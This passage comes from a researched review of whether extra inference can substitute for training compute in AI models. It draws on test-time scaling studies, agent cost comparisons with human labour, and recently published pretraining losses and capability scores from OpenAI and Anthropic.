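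Extra inference on the smaller model generally beat the larger model on easy and medium problems and when R was low, but more pretraining usually worked better on hard problems and when R was high. No method made much progress at the hardest level. As on the left side of the curve, extra inference improved results on problems the model could already solve some of the time and did little for the rest.

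Snell and colleagues did not count the compute for the 2,048 attempts they used to judge each problem's difficulty. For the comparison with the larger model, they sorted the problems using the correct answers, which a real user would not have. They also tested only putting all the extra compute into a larger model or all of it into longer answers, while a developer could divide it between the two.

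Later work found much larger effects on similar problems. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on a set of 500 mathematics problems, and a 7-billion-parameter model beat both o1 and DeepSeek-R1. The best method again depended on the model, the scoring model and the difficulty of the problem. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested eight open models on four sets of reasoning problems and also found that no method was always best.

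These results provide little evidence about other subjects. Snell and colleagues chose competition mathematics because they expected running a model longer to help most when the model already has the knowledge it needs and the difficulty is drawing conclusions from it. Small models know less than large ones, so they would do worse on questions that depend on obscure facts.

### Evidence from released models

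*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives a broader estimate. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to examine whether longer inference would undermine a proposed international limit on training compute. The analysis uses existing data, combining scores and token counts published by the testing firm Artificial Analysis with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute.

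The main analysis used four benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, the 2025 AIME, Humanity's Last Exam (a set of very hard academic questions) and a test of reasoning over long documents. Ruiloba Portilla sorted the results into bands by training compute and by the total tokens the model wrote, then averaged the ten best scores in each combination of bands. Models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens.

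The exchange rate comes from the point where each band reaches 70% on GPQA Diamond. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens for the whole benchmark, and models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts imply a smaller one:

log₁₀(1,600,000 / 111,300) = log₁₀ 14.4 ≈ 1.16

A difference of 1.4 would require 2.8 million tokens. The corrected figure is close to Jones's 1.2 and still fits the rule of thumb of somewhat more than one order of magnitude.

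That agreement may be partly luck. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so if each total covers one pass through them, the two groups averaged about 560 and 8,100 tokens per question. The first is typical of a model that answers without much reasoning, and the second of a reasoning model. The comparison may therefore be between larger models without much RL and smaller ones with a lot of it. If so, RL accounts for some of the effect attributed to longer answers.

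Token counts are also an imperfect measure of compute, because smaller models use less compute per token. If developers followed the Chinchilla rule, a model trained with a tenth of the compute would have about 3.2 times fewer parameters and use about 3.2 times less compute per token. Generating 14.4 times as many tokens would then take only 4.5 times as many FLOP, which gives an r of about 0.7.

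Averaging the ten best scores also favors bands with many models, which will tend to have better top scores even if their typical model is no better. The bands also mix models from different years. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold each year. At that rate, a model trained two years later needs about one-ninth of the compute for the same performance, which would hide nearly all of a tenfold difference in training compute. Ruiloba Portilla says that scarce data is the main limitation and that estimates of training compute for closed models are uncertain enough to affect the exchange rate.

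Comparing two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, avoids some of these problems. OpenAI released them on the same day, and users can set either one to low or high reasoning effort. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train but has only 1.4 times as many active parameters (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion), so generating a token takes nearly the same compute. It scored higher than the smaller model at every token budget.

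How much each model gained from extra tokens depended on the task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model's score rose 5.15 times as fast as the smaller one's for the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, a test in which models use tools to help customers, the smaller model gained more. The larger model generally had the advantage on harder benchmarks. Each rate comes from two points, low effort and high effort, so a small error in a score could change the ratio considerably.

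Ruiloba Portilla concludes that inference replaces training most effectively on harder and longer tasks, but the gpt-oss results suggest the opposite. If the better-trained model also gains more from each additional token, the smaller one falls further behind as both run for longer. This matches what Snell and colleagues found on hard mathematics problems.

In the same data, developers have mostly been moving in the opposite direction along the curve, towards more training and less compute for inference. Relative to the size that the Chinchilla rule recommends for their training compute, models have shrunk by 42% a year, or by half about every 15 months.

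Long inference can also become training. A developer can let a model think for a long time, keep its best answers and train the next model on them, as DeepSeek did with the answers of its specialist models for V3.2. Ruiloba Portilla could not observe how widely developers repeat this cycle, but found that the cost of running one set of benchmarks at a fixed level of performance had fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, which makes such data much cheaper to produce. (A weighted average without one outlier gives a factor of 27.)

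### Where longer runs stop helping

Ruiloba Portilla also grouped models by the half-year in which they were released. In every period, scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off or fell. Scores at a given number of tokens increased over time, and on three of the four benchmarks newer models generally needed more tokens to reach their best scores. The rate of improvement per token before scores peaked showed no consistent trend over time.

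The plateaus are weaker evidence of a limit than they may seem. Each point averages a different set of models, so the curve can flatten because the models that generate the most tokens are inefficient, even if each would improve with more tokens. Scores also cannot exceed 100%. The data cover only single runs through each benchmark, so they don't show what models could score with repeated attempts and a way to choose among them.

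The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) avoided the first of these problems in *More compute, more capability* by running the same models with different token limits. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering by about 25%. About 8% of its cybersecurity tasks took at least 10 million tokens for any model to solve, and some took 50 million. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual limit. AISI suggests that long runs help when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack, and help little when feedback is weak or absent.

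Newer models gained more from high token limits than older ones. With 2.5 million tokens, one recent model could complete cybersecurity tasks about 40 minutes long 80% of the time. With 50 million, it could complete tasks about 4 hours long at the same rate. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports the same pattern across up to 12 models and seven benchmarks. Repeated submissions helped on most of the benchmarks, while the value of longer runs and parallel attempts varied.

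AISI's results also suggest why the right leg of the curve runs flat where it does. The fewest tokens that any model needed for a task rose roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take, because longer tasks require the model to carry out more steps. With a limit below 30 million tokens, no model AISI tested completed an exercise that would take an expert about 20 hours. More training may reduce the number of tokens a model wastes on such a task, but the model still has to carry out the necessary steps.

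METR (2026) sees some reason to believe that new models can reach certain scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any cost. That would put a firm limit on how far inference can replace training. But newer models differ from older ones in their methods as well as their compute, so neither METR's observation nor AISI's tests show how much additional training compute it takes to move that limit.

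### Thinking for longer than in training

In RL, a model practises on attempts of limited length. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that it matters greatly whether longer runs still help beyond that length. If a model's longest chains of thought in RL had 100,000 tokens, its results might stop improving at 100,000 tokens, or they might still be improving at a million or more. Tillman calls the second case compute extrapolation.

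A single very long training task would raise the maximum FLOP per task without teaching the model much, so Tillman instead measures from a level N, where 99% of training compute went to tasks that used no more than N FLOP each. If a run used 10^17 FLOP on every task except one, which took 10^21, N would normally still be 10^17.

Two numbers describe how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which its performance stops rising. The slope, p, compares its progress beyond N with the trend below N:

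performance = f(N) + p × [f(C) − f(N)]

C is the compute the model uses on a task, and f is the curve fitted to its results below N. Suppose a model scores 50% at N and f predicts 60% at ten times N. If the model actually scores 55% there, p is 0.5. If it stays at 50%, p is zero, which means the model does not extrapolate at all.

Tillman thinks that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were limited to the lengths they saw in training, and that developers began to master extrapolation beyond those lengths only in the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some subjects. The claim about the older models fits the jump in R1-Zero's accuracy when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, which suggests that the old limit had reduced its accuracy. The claim about recent progress is harder for outsiders to confirm, because developers do not publish how much compute their models use on each training task. AISI's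 successes at 50 million tokens would be evidence of extrapolation if the models rarely trained on attempts that long, but by Lambert's estimate some RL attempts already run to millions of tokens.

Even before reasoning models, some models improved when run somewhat longer than in training. Jones trained networks with 64-node searches, and they played substantially better with larger ones, in tests of up to eight times that size. Snell and colleagues trained a model to revise its answers with at most four earlier answers in view. Its accuracy kept improving after the fourth revision, though it was still shown only the latest four answers. Tillman claims that general models can now improve in a similar way when run for much longer than in training. He suspects that many methods have ceilings between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times N, or none at all. He expects the highest ceilings in subjects where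 partial progress is easy to recognise, such as mathematics and cybersecurity.

If Tillman is right, a developer would no longer have to pay for very long attempts in training before anyone could benefit from very long runs. He expects this to make the most impressive AI capabilities advance faster and to change competition between developers. Testing for dangerous capabilities would become much harder, because a user with a large budget could get a model to produce results it never produced in training.

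Extrapolation would extend the range over which inference can replace training, but the amount of inference needed might change. If p is 0.5, each tenfold increase in inference beyond the range of training adds half as much performance as one within it, so replacing the same amount of training takes twice as many orders of magnitude of inference. An r of 1.2 within the range would become 2.4 beyond it, and making up for ten times less training would take about 250 times more inference instead of about 16.

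## Do recent gains come from better models or from longer answers?

Recent gains come from both better models and longer answers, and the share from each varies by model and task. One early reasoning model showed most of its improvement on mathematics and science questions only when it wrote much longer answers. But in later tests with equal token limits, newer models still solved more tasks than older ones. Agents use more tokens than before because they take on longer tasks, which would also cost more to have a person do.

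Whether gains come from better models or longer answers determines who pays for them. A developer pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its users, while someone has to pay for inference every time the model runs.

### An estimate from two Claude models

Anson Ho and Arden Berg made an early estimate in August 2025, in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They worked out how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would have needed to match a reasoning model's score. This ratio is called the compute-equivalent gain, and they calculated it in four steps:

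1. Take a family of models from one developer and fit an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark score.
2. Choose a reasoning model and the ordinary model that the developer probably started from.
3. Use the curve to find how much pretraining compute would produce the reasoning model's score.
4. Divide that amount by the ordinary model's pretraining compute.

The gain on GPQA Diamond was about 9 for o1 and GPT-4o. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessor, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute used to train these models.

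Users can turn off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking, which let Ho and Berg estimate that training and thinking contributed about equally to the gain. These gains multiply, so an even split of a tenfold gain means a factor of about 3.2 from each.

Ho and Berg considered these figures highly uncertain, partly because they had few models to work with. Newer models in a family also benefit from better pretraining methods. The curve includes that benefit in the effect of compute, so it may understate how much compute would be needed to match the gain from reasoning. The gain also varied by subject. Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks they examined, and it made little difference to creative writing or to guessing where a photo was taken.

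Another problem with the even split is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking off, so part of the gain that Ho and Berg credited to training came with longer answers.

### The same models at equal answer length

Ord corrected for this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025). Using the same data, he compared the two models at the same number of tokens. If S_old and S_new are the models' scores, t₀ is the length of the older model's answers and t₁ is the length of the newer model's longest answers, the total gain has two parts:

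S_new(t₁) − S_old(t₀) = [S_new(t₀) − S_old(t₀)] + [S_new(t₁) − S_new(t₀)]

The first bracket is the gain at equal length, which Ord calls the RL boost. The second is the further gain from longer answers.

The newer model never wrote answers as short as t₀, so Ord had to estimate its score at that length. He plotted its score at each thinking setting against the number of tokens on a logarithmic scale. The points lay close to a straight line, which he extended back to t₀. The gains, in percentage points, were:

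| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer answers | Total gain | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 34 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 24 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 49 | 92% |

The longest answers used up to 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers on MATH Level 5, a set of high-school competition problems, and more than 10 times as many on GPQA Diamond.

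These results conflict less with the even split than they seem to. On Ord's line for MATH Level 5, a 30-fold increase in tokens adds 28 points, so a two- to three-fold increase adds 6 to 9. With thinking off, the newer model should therefore score 12 to 15 points above the older one, which is 34% to 44% of the total gain. Most of the remaining difference could come from the units, since Ho and Berg measured the gain in equivalent compute and Ord measured it in percentage points.

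Both analyses assume that Anthropic made Claude 3.7 Sonnet by adding reasoning training to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking as an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which makes the assumption plausible but does not rule out other changes. As Ord points out, if there were other changes, RL accounts for even less of the gain at equal length. The split between the gain at equal length and the gain from longer answers would stay the same.

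The straight line is harder to justify, because scores cannot fall below 0% or rise above 100%. On the mock AIME, the older model scored so low that the true curve probably flattens before reaching t₀. The newer model's score at that length would then be higher than the line implies, so the gain at equal length would be larger. Ord tried S-shaped curves and found that the gain from longer answers was still much larger than the gain at equal length. Even if the gain at equal length were 12 points instead of 4, longer answers would account for 37 of the 49 points, or 76%.

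The split also depends on which change comes first in the calculation. Ord improves the model and then lengthens its answers. If the older model's answers were lengthened first, and it gained nothing from 30 times as many tokens, the whole gain would be attributed to the better model. By Ord's account, the gain required both the RL and the extra tokens, and 82% is the share that users could get only by paying for longer answers.

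All of this evidence comes from one pair of models. Ord thought it was more important to compare successive generations of reasoning models, but outsiders cannot easily separate the effect of RL from the other changes between releases.

### Longer tasks take more tokens

In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (February 2026), Ryan Greenblatt objects that inference costs are rising both because models do longer tasks and because they use more computation on a given task. People also charge more for longer tasks, so Greenblatt measures a model's cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. He counts only a rise in that fraction as inference scaling.

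In this invented example, a software engineer costs $120 an hour:

| | Human time | Human cost | Model's cost | Model's cost relative to human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 hour | $120 | $3 | 2.5% |
| Newer model, same effort | 4 hours | $480 | $12 | 2.5% |
| Newer model, more effort | 4 hours | $480 | $48 | 10% |

The model's cost per task is four times as high in the second row as in the first, but it is the same fraction of the human cost. Developers could repeat that step indefinitely without AI becoming more expensive than people. In the third row, the model costs 16 times as much as in the first, with a factor of four from the longer task and another factor of four from inference scaling. Two more fourfold increases from inference scaling would raise the model's cost to 40% and then 160% of the human cost.

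METR (2026) measures ability by the inverse of this fraction. Its human-relative cost is the amount a person would need to spend to reach a given score, divided by the amount the agent needs. In the example, this ratio is 40 in the first two rows and 10 in the third.

Greenblatt expects an agent's cost to rise in proportion to task length at first, as a person's does. Beyond some length, the agent needs more and more computation for each further improvement. He suspects that progress in 2025 came mostly from models that could handle longer tasks before reaching that point. His charts of this pattern use made-up numbers, which he labels as fake data. He also allows for exceptions, such as the AI systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably relied on much more inference relative to human cost.

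Greenblatt's objection applies to time horizons, where newer models get credit for completing longer tasks. It does not affect Ord's comparison of the two Claude models. Both models answered the same questions, so the extra tokens count as inference scaling under Greenblatt's definition too.

AISI's finding that longer tasks need more tokens supports it. Across 211 software tasks and 78 cybersecurity tasks, the relation between the fewest tokens any agent needed and human time was roughly

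tokens ∝ (human time)^a

with a between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task ten times as long therefore needs 5 to 10 times as many tokens, and at a constant price per token, the cost relative to a person stays the same or falls by up to half. AISI's rough examples imply much faster growth, from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. If that meant a thousandfold increase, a would be about 1.7. AISI had not yet published the full analysis, so the fitted values are provisional. They also describe the cheapest success by any agent, which may be far below what a typical run costs.

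### What agents cost compared with people

Ord had tried to measure this cost before Greenblatt wrote, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). He used a METR chart that plotted the time horizons of several agents against cost. He divided the cost by the time horizon to get an hourly rate, where the hours are how long a person would take to do the same work. If costs grow faster than time horizons, agents become less competitive with people even as they handle longer tasks.

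For each agent, Ord found the point with the lowest hourly rate, which he called the sweet spot. He also marked a saturation point, where spending 10% more lengthens the time horizon by only 1%. At their sweet spots, agents cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 an hour for o3, compared with the chart's human rate of about $120 an hour.

Agents cost more per hour on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour for 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour for two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour for tasks at its full time horizon of 1.5 hours, nearly three times the human rate. Grok 4 cost about $13 an hour when its performance levelled off. Agents with longer time horizons also tended to cost more per hour, which Ord took as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially.

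He warned against relying heavily on the OpenAI figures, because METR had estimated those costs from o1's prices. The chart also included only a few models, and he had not plotted hourly rates against release dates.

Another problem is that dividing a spending limit in the chart by the time horizon at that limit overstates the typical hourly rate. The limit applies to each task and has to be high enough for the most expensive successes, including some on tasks much longer than the time horizon. Most runs cost far less.

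In METR's data on individual runs, successful runs on tasks near a model's time horizon typically cost about 3% of what a person would, with tokens valued at public prices. That share has not risen as models have improved. The 3% figure is probably too low for tasks in general, because models tend to succeed on the cheaper tasks of a given length. It also excludes failed runs. If a model succeeds half the time and failed runs cost as much as successful ones, the cost per success doubles to 6% of the human cost, which is still far below Ord's highest figures.

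Agents compare less well with people when success means improving on work that experts have already refined. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) measures the budget at which people start to achieve more than an agent for the same money. METR tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that each 1% improvement by people cost very roughly $2,500, based on interviews with two prolific contributors and estimates by a language model. It started six agents from a version that trained in 85.56 seconds.

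After more than $10,000 of spending, METR estimated expenditure horizons of $0 to $3,000. Retesting showed that the apparent progress made by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 was statistical noise, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements. On this task, a large budget could not make up for a weaker model. Experiments accounted for about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so the token bill alone would have understated the cost of the agents' work.

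### Newer models with the same number of tokens

The most direct way to separate better models from longer answers is to give old and new models the same token limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) did this with three generations each of Claude Opus and GPT-5, using the same tools and instructions. The analysis also included a separate set of cybersecurity tests on a wider range of models. It divided progress into three parts:

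- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solved in at least two separate runs.
- Reliability is how often it solved those tasks across repeated runs.
- Efficiency is how few tokens it needed for a solution.

Reach increased with each generation on all six benchmarks in this analysis, and reliability increased on five. Efficiency improved on four, with no clear change on Humanity's Last Exam or FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. The gains came mainly from solving more tasks and solving them more consistently. Newer models therefore improved without higher token limits, although many of their gains appeared only when the limits were generous.

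Higher token limits also raised scores on some benchmarks. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, averaged across the models. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points.

AISI found that both better models and longer answers have increased time horizons for cybersecurity. With a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time has doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that growth cannot come from higher token limits. Raising the limit to 50 million tokens made the trend about 60% steeper for models released over the most recent year and increased the best models' time horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

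The limit rose 20-fold and task length sevenfold, so the limit per hour of human work rose about 2.9-fold. Under Greenblatt's distinction, most of the increase accompanied longer tasks, and the rest was inference scaling. This split is rough because many runs end before they reach the limit.

Models have also improved when they cannot write out their reasoning, but more slowly. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* found that time horizons without a chain of thought double about half as fast as in METR's original trend, where they doubled every 182 days. The paper attributes most capability gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. The comparison is inexact because the two trends come from different kinds of tasks. It also doesn't show how much models gained by writing more and how much by making better use of what they wrote.

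In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how fast benchmark scores rose over time, with and without holding constant the cost of running the benchmark. They measured progress in log-odds, ln(Y / (1 − Y)) for a score Y, to reduce the distortion near 0% and 100%. Among the models offering the best performance for their price, the yearly gain on GPQA Diamond fell from 1.30 to 0.68 when cost was held constant, so higher spending was associated with about half of the progress. The reductions were much smaller for software engineering (from 1.10 to 0.89) and the mock AIME (from 2.6 to 2.2).

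This does not show that longer answers caused half of the progress on GPQA Diamond, because larger models also cost more to run. The result also depends on which models the calculation includes. Among the seven models that set new records, holding cost constant made no difference to the rate of progress.

The small effect on the mock AIME is compatible with Ord's 92% because the two figures measure different things. Ord compared two models at a fixed answer length, while Gundlach and colleagues followed many models over 19 months at a fixed price. Over that time, tokens became cheaper and models used them better, so a fixed budget bought much more useful reasoning.

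### The falling cost of the same result

Denain of Epoch AI argues that this decline makes the burden of inference costs less lasting than Ord suggests. Denain estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens at high reasoning effort to score around 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score at low effort with only 5 million. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the saving was about threefold over eight months, or a little over fivefold a year:

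3^(12/8) ≈ 5.2

Gundlach and colleagues found similar rates for models on the price-performance frontier between April 2024 and November 2025. The cost of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 a year on GPQA Diamond and 12 a year on the mock AIME. They had too little data on software engineering to be sure that costs had fallen at all.

Better chips explain only a small part of the decline. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a threefold yearly reduction to better algorithms, broadly defined to include training data and model design. They attribute some of the rest to competition between providers.

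One of those improvements is distillation, which can let a smaller model reach the same results at lower cost. Developers can also train models to reason more concisely, as Anthropic did between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. A gain that first required very long answers can therefore later require only short ones.

Denain expects the decline to slow eventually, because very small models may never make good general agents. Benchmarks may also exaggerate the decline, since distilled models tend to do better on tests than in other uses.

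The best performance has become more expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the record-holding model on a benchmark rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year. The questions stayed the same, so longer tasks cannot explain the increase. As a result, most users can't afford a new capability until some time after a model first has it. If a capability initially costs ten times what a user is willing to pay, and its price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 per year, the user could afford it in about 12 to 17 months.

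## Does pretraining still predict which models are strongest?

Better pretraining still makes a model stronger when later training is similar, so it predicts strength well among models from the same company and period. It fails to predict strength when later training differs. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss but very different abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic published the figures behind both findings in late 2026. Their disclosures also suggest that pretraining FLOP is a much poorer guide than pretraining loss, because better algorithms let a company reach a low loss with less compute.

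### What OpenAI and Anthropic measured

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's figures on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that most methods in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes from training a very good predictor of text. If so, developers should track how good the predictor is, and he proposed using that measure to set shared limits on AI development.

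Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. For each token of a test text, take the probability p that the model gave to the token that really came next. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of the negative natural logarithms over all n tokens:

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

GPT-4o has a loss of about 0.904, which means it typically gives the right token a probability of about 40% (e^−0.904). GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, which corresponds to a probability of about 47%. An unreleased OpenAI model from November reached a loss of 0.732, which corresponds to about 48%.

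A model that predicts text better can also compress it more, because a good code can store a token to which the model assigns probability p in about −log₂ p bits. If GPT-4o and Astra split text into the same tokens, Astra's pretrained model could compress the test text into 16% less space than GPT-4o's.

The test text came from OpenAI's own codebase, and the company had relied on this test for some time. Public text is a poor test because a model may have seen it in training, while OpenAI knows that its private code has not leaked. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on a discussion among OpenAI staff, quotes their joke that a model "is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code).

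Anthropic responded on 4 December with losses for its own models, from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. Anthropic could not have tested its models on OpenAI's private code, so only differences in loss between models from the same company are meaningful.

### How closely loss tracked capability

Along with its losses, Anthropic published capability scores from AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below appear in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心.

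| Model | Date | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October 2024 | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Unreleased model | August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
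| Unreleased model | September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The seven models from 2026 form 21 pairs, and in 20 of them the model with the lower loss has the higher score. In the remaining pair, Opus 5.5 scored higher than the unreleased August model despite having a higher loss.

Loss and scores would agree to some extent anyway, because almost everything about AI models improved during 2026. Comparing models from the same month removes most of that effect. The unreleased August model had a loss 0.010 lower than Fable 5.1's and scored 1.2 points higher. The unreleased September model had a loss 0.012 lower than Opus 5.5's and scored 4.4 points higher. But Anthropic may have trained the unreleased models with newer RL, so lower loss may not explain the whole difference in scores.

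The table also shows scores rising with little or no change in loss. All three Sonnet models have the same loss, yet their scores rose by 10.5 points in eight months. Of those points, 7.6 came with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first of the three to have extended thinking. The unreleased August model and Fable 5.2 differ by only 0.001 in loss, but Fable 5.2 scored 3.6 points higher.

### GPT-4o and o3

OpenAI's models show the gap more sharply:

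| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

These scores are from Anthropic's index, not the public ECI, as 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) confirms. The two indexes agree closely where they overlap. Epoch AI gives o1 a score of 142.7 and o3 147.1 (90% interval 145.3 to 148.5). Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, which may raise Claude's scores relative to OpenAI's but does not affect comparisons between OpenAI models.

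o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the public index, with almost no difference in loss. The best models have gained about 14 points a year on that index since reasoning models arrived, so the gap is more than a year and a half of progress at that rate. Nearly all of the gap must come from what happened after pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of it to RL.

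Comparing GPT-4o and o3 does not show how much of the gain came from RL itself and how much from the longer answers that RL made useful, because o3 got its score while thinking at length. The comparison also does not settle whether OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4o. The two would have equal losses if they shared a base, but also if o3 had a new base of about the same quality. Equal losses do not imply equal pretraining FLOP either, since a newer base could have reached the same loss with better algorithms and less compute.

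Pretraining still mattered. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 are the better pair for judging its effect, because neither is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower, and it scores 10 points higher. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what o3's RL would have achieved on GPT-4.5's base, but in the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, models with better pretraining stayed ahead after the same amount of RL.

### A test on open models

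Open-weight models allow a more systematic check, because anyone can download the pretrained version and measure its loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, did this for 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All the test text dated from after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and Ivanov adjusted the losses for differences in how the models divide text into tokens. The fitted formula has the form

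ECI = a − b × loss + 6.9 × t

where t is the release date in years, and a and b are constants. Loss and date together account for 90% of the variation in scores. Two models with the same loss but released a year apart would differ by 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about 52% of the pace of progress would have continued without any improvement in loss. The 95% interval runs from 35% to 75%.

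This is the best available estimate of how much a model's loss leaves out, though the date term includes longer answers as well as RL, and also fine-tuning on the output of stronger models, which open developers use heavily. Ivanov was unsure whether the result would hold for the leading closed models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures broadly fit it, since both show large gains at equal loss and further gains when loss falls.

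### The faster fall in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR. The fitted loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

In the blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. The post attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period, apart from GPT-4.5, to post-training and the move to reasoning models. Pretraining began improving again with GPT-5.3.

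OpenAI may have improved its pretraining methods in those years even though the loss stayed flat, using them to make models cheaper instead of stronger. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a company could match GPT-4's loss almost three years later with about a twentieth of the compute.

The sudden bend has also raised doubts about the measurement. OpenAI acknowledged that its test text is small. Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape might be an artefact. He also objected that newer models train on more code, which would lower their loss on a codebase without an equal improvement elsewhere. Ivanov's results ease the concern about code, because they were nearly the same with web text, code or a mixture of other writing.

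OpenAI switched to a larger token vocabulary with GPT-4o, so each token covers more text on average and is harder to predict. If the published figures do not correct for this, they understate the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and overstate the later acceleration.

Even if loss has really been falling faster, capability as measured by the ECI has not sped up to the same extent. METR puts the speed-up in loss at about 4 to 10 times, according to 机器之心. In the scores above, GPT-4.5 gained about 3.6 points over GPT-4o for each 0.01 reduction in loss, while Astra gained only about 1.9 over o3, even though OpenAI's RL presumably improved as well. Pretraining loss can therefore rank similar models well but still be a misleading measure of how fast AI is progressing.

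### Loss without the FLOP

Raschka concludes from OpenAI's chart of loss against date that pretraining has not reached a plateau, but would like to see the chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. The current version shows that OpenAI's pretrained models improved, but not how much compute the improvement took.

Anthropic revealed that it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10^26 FLOP. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said that some used considerably less and that much of the recent gain came from algorithms (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Kaplan argued that total training compute is now a much worse indicator of a model's ability than pretraining loss.

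GPT-4.5 probably used more compute than most of the 2026 Claude models, but its score of 137 is far below those of Anthropic's leading models, some of which used less than 10^26 FLOP. RL explains part of that difference. But FLOP has also become a less reliable predictor of loss within pretraining, starting when Chinchilla beat Gopher with the same compute.

### Claude Mythos Preview

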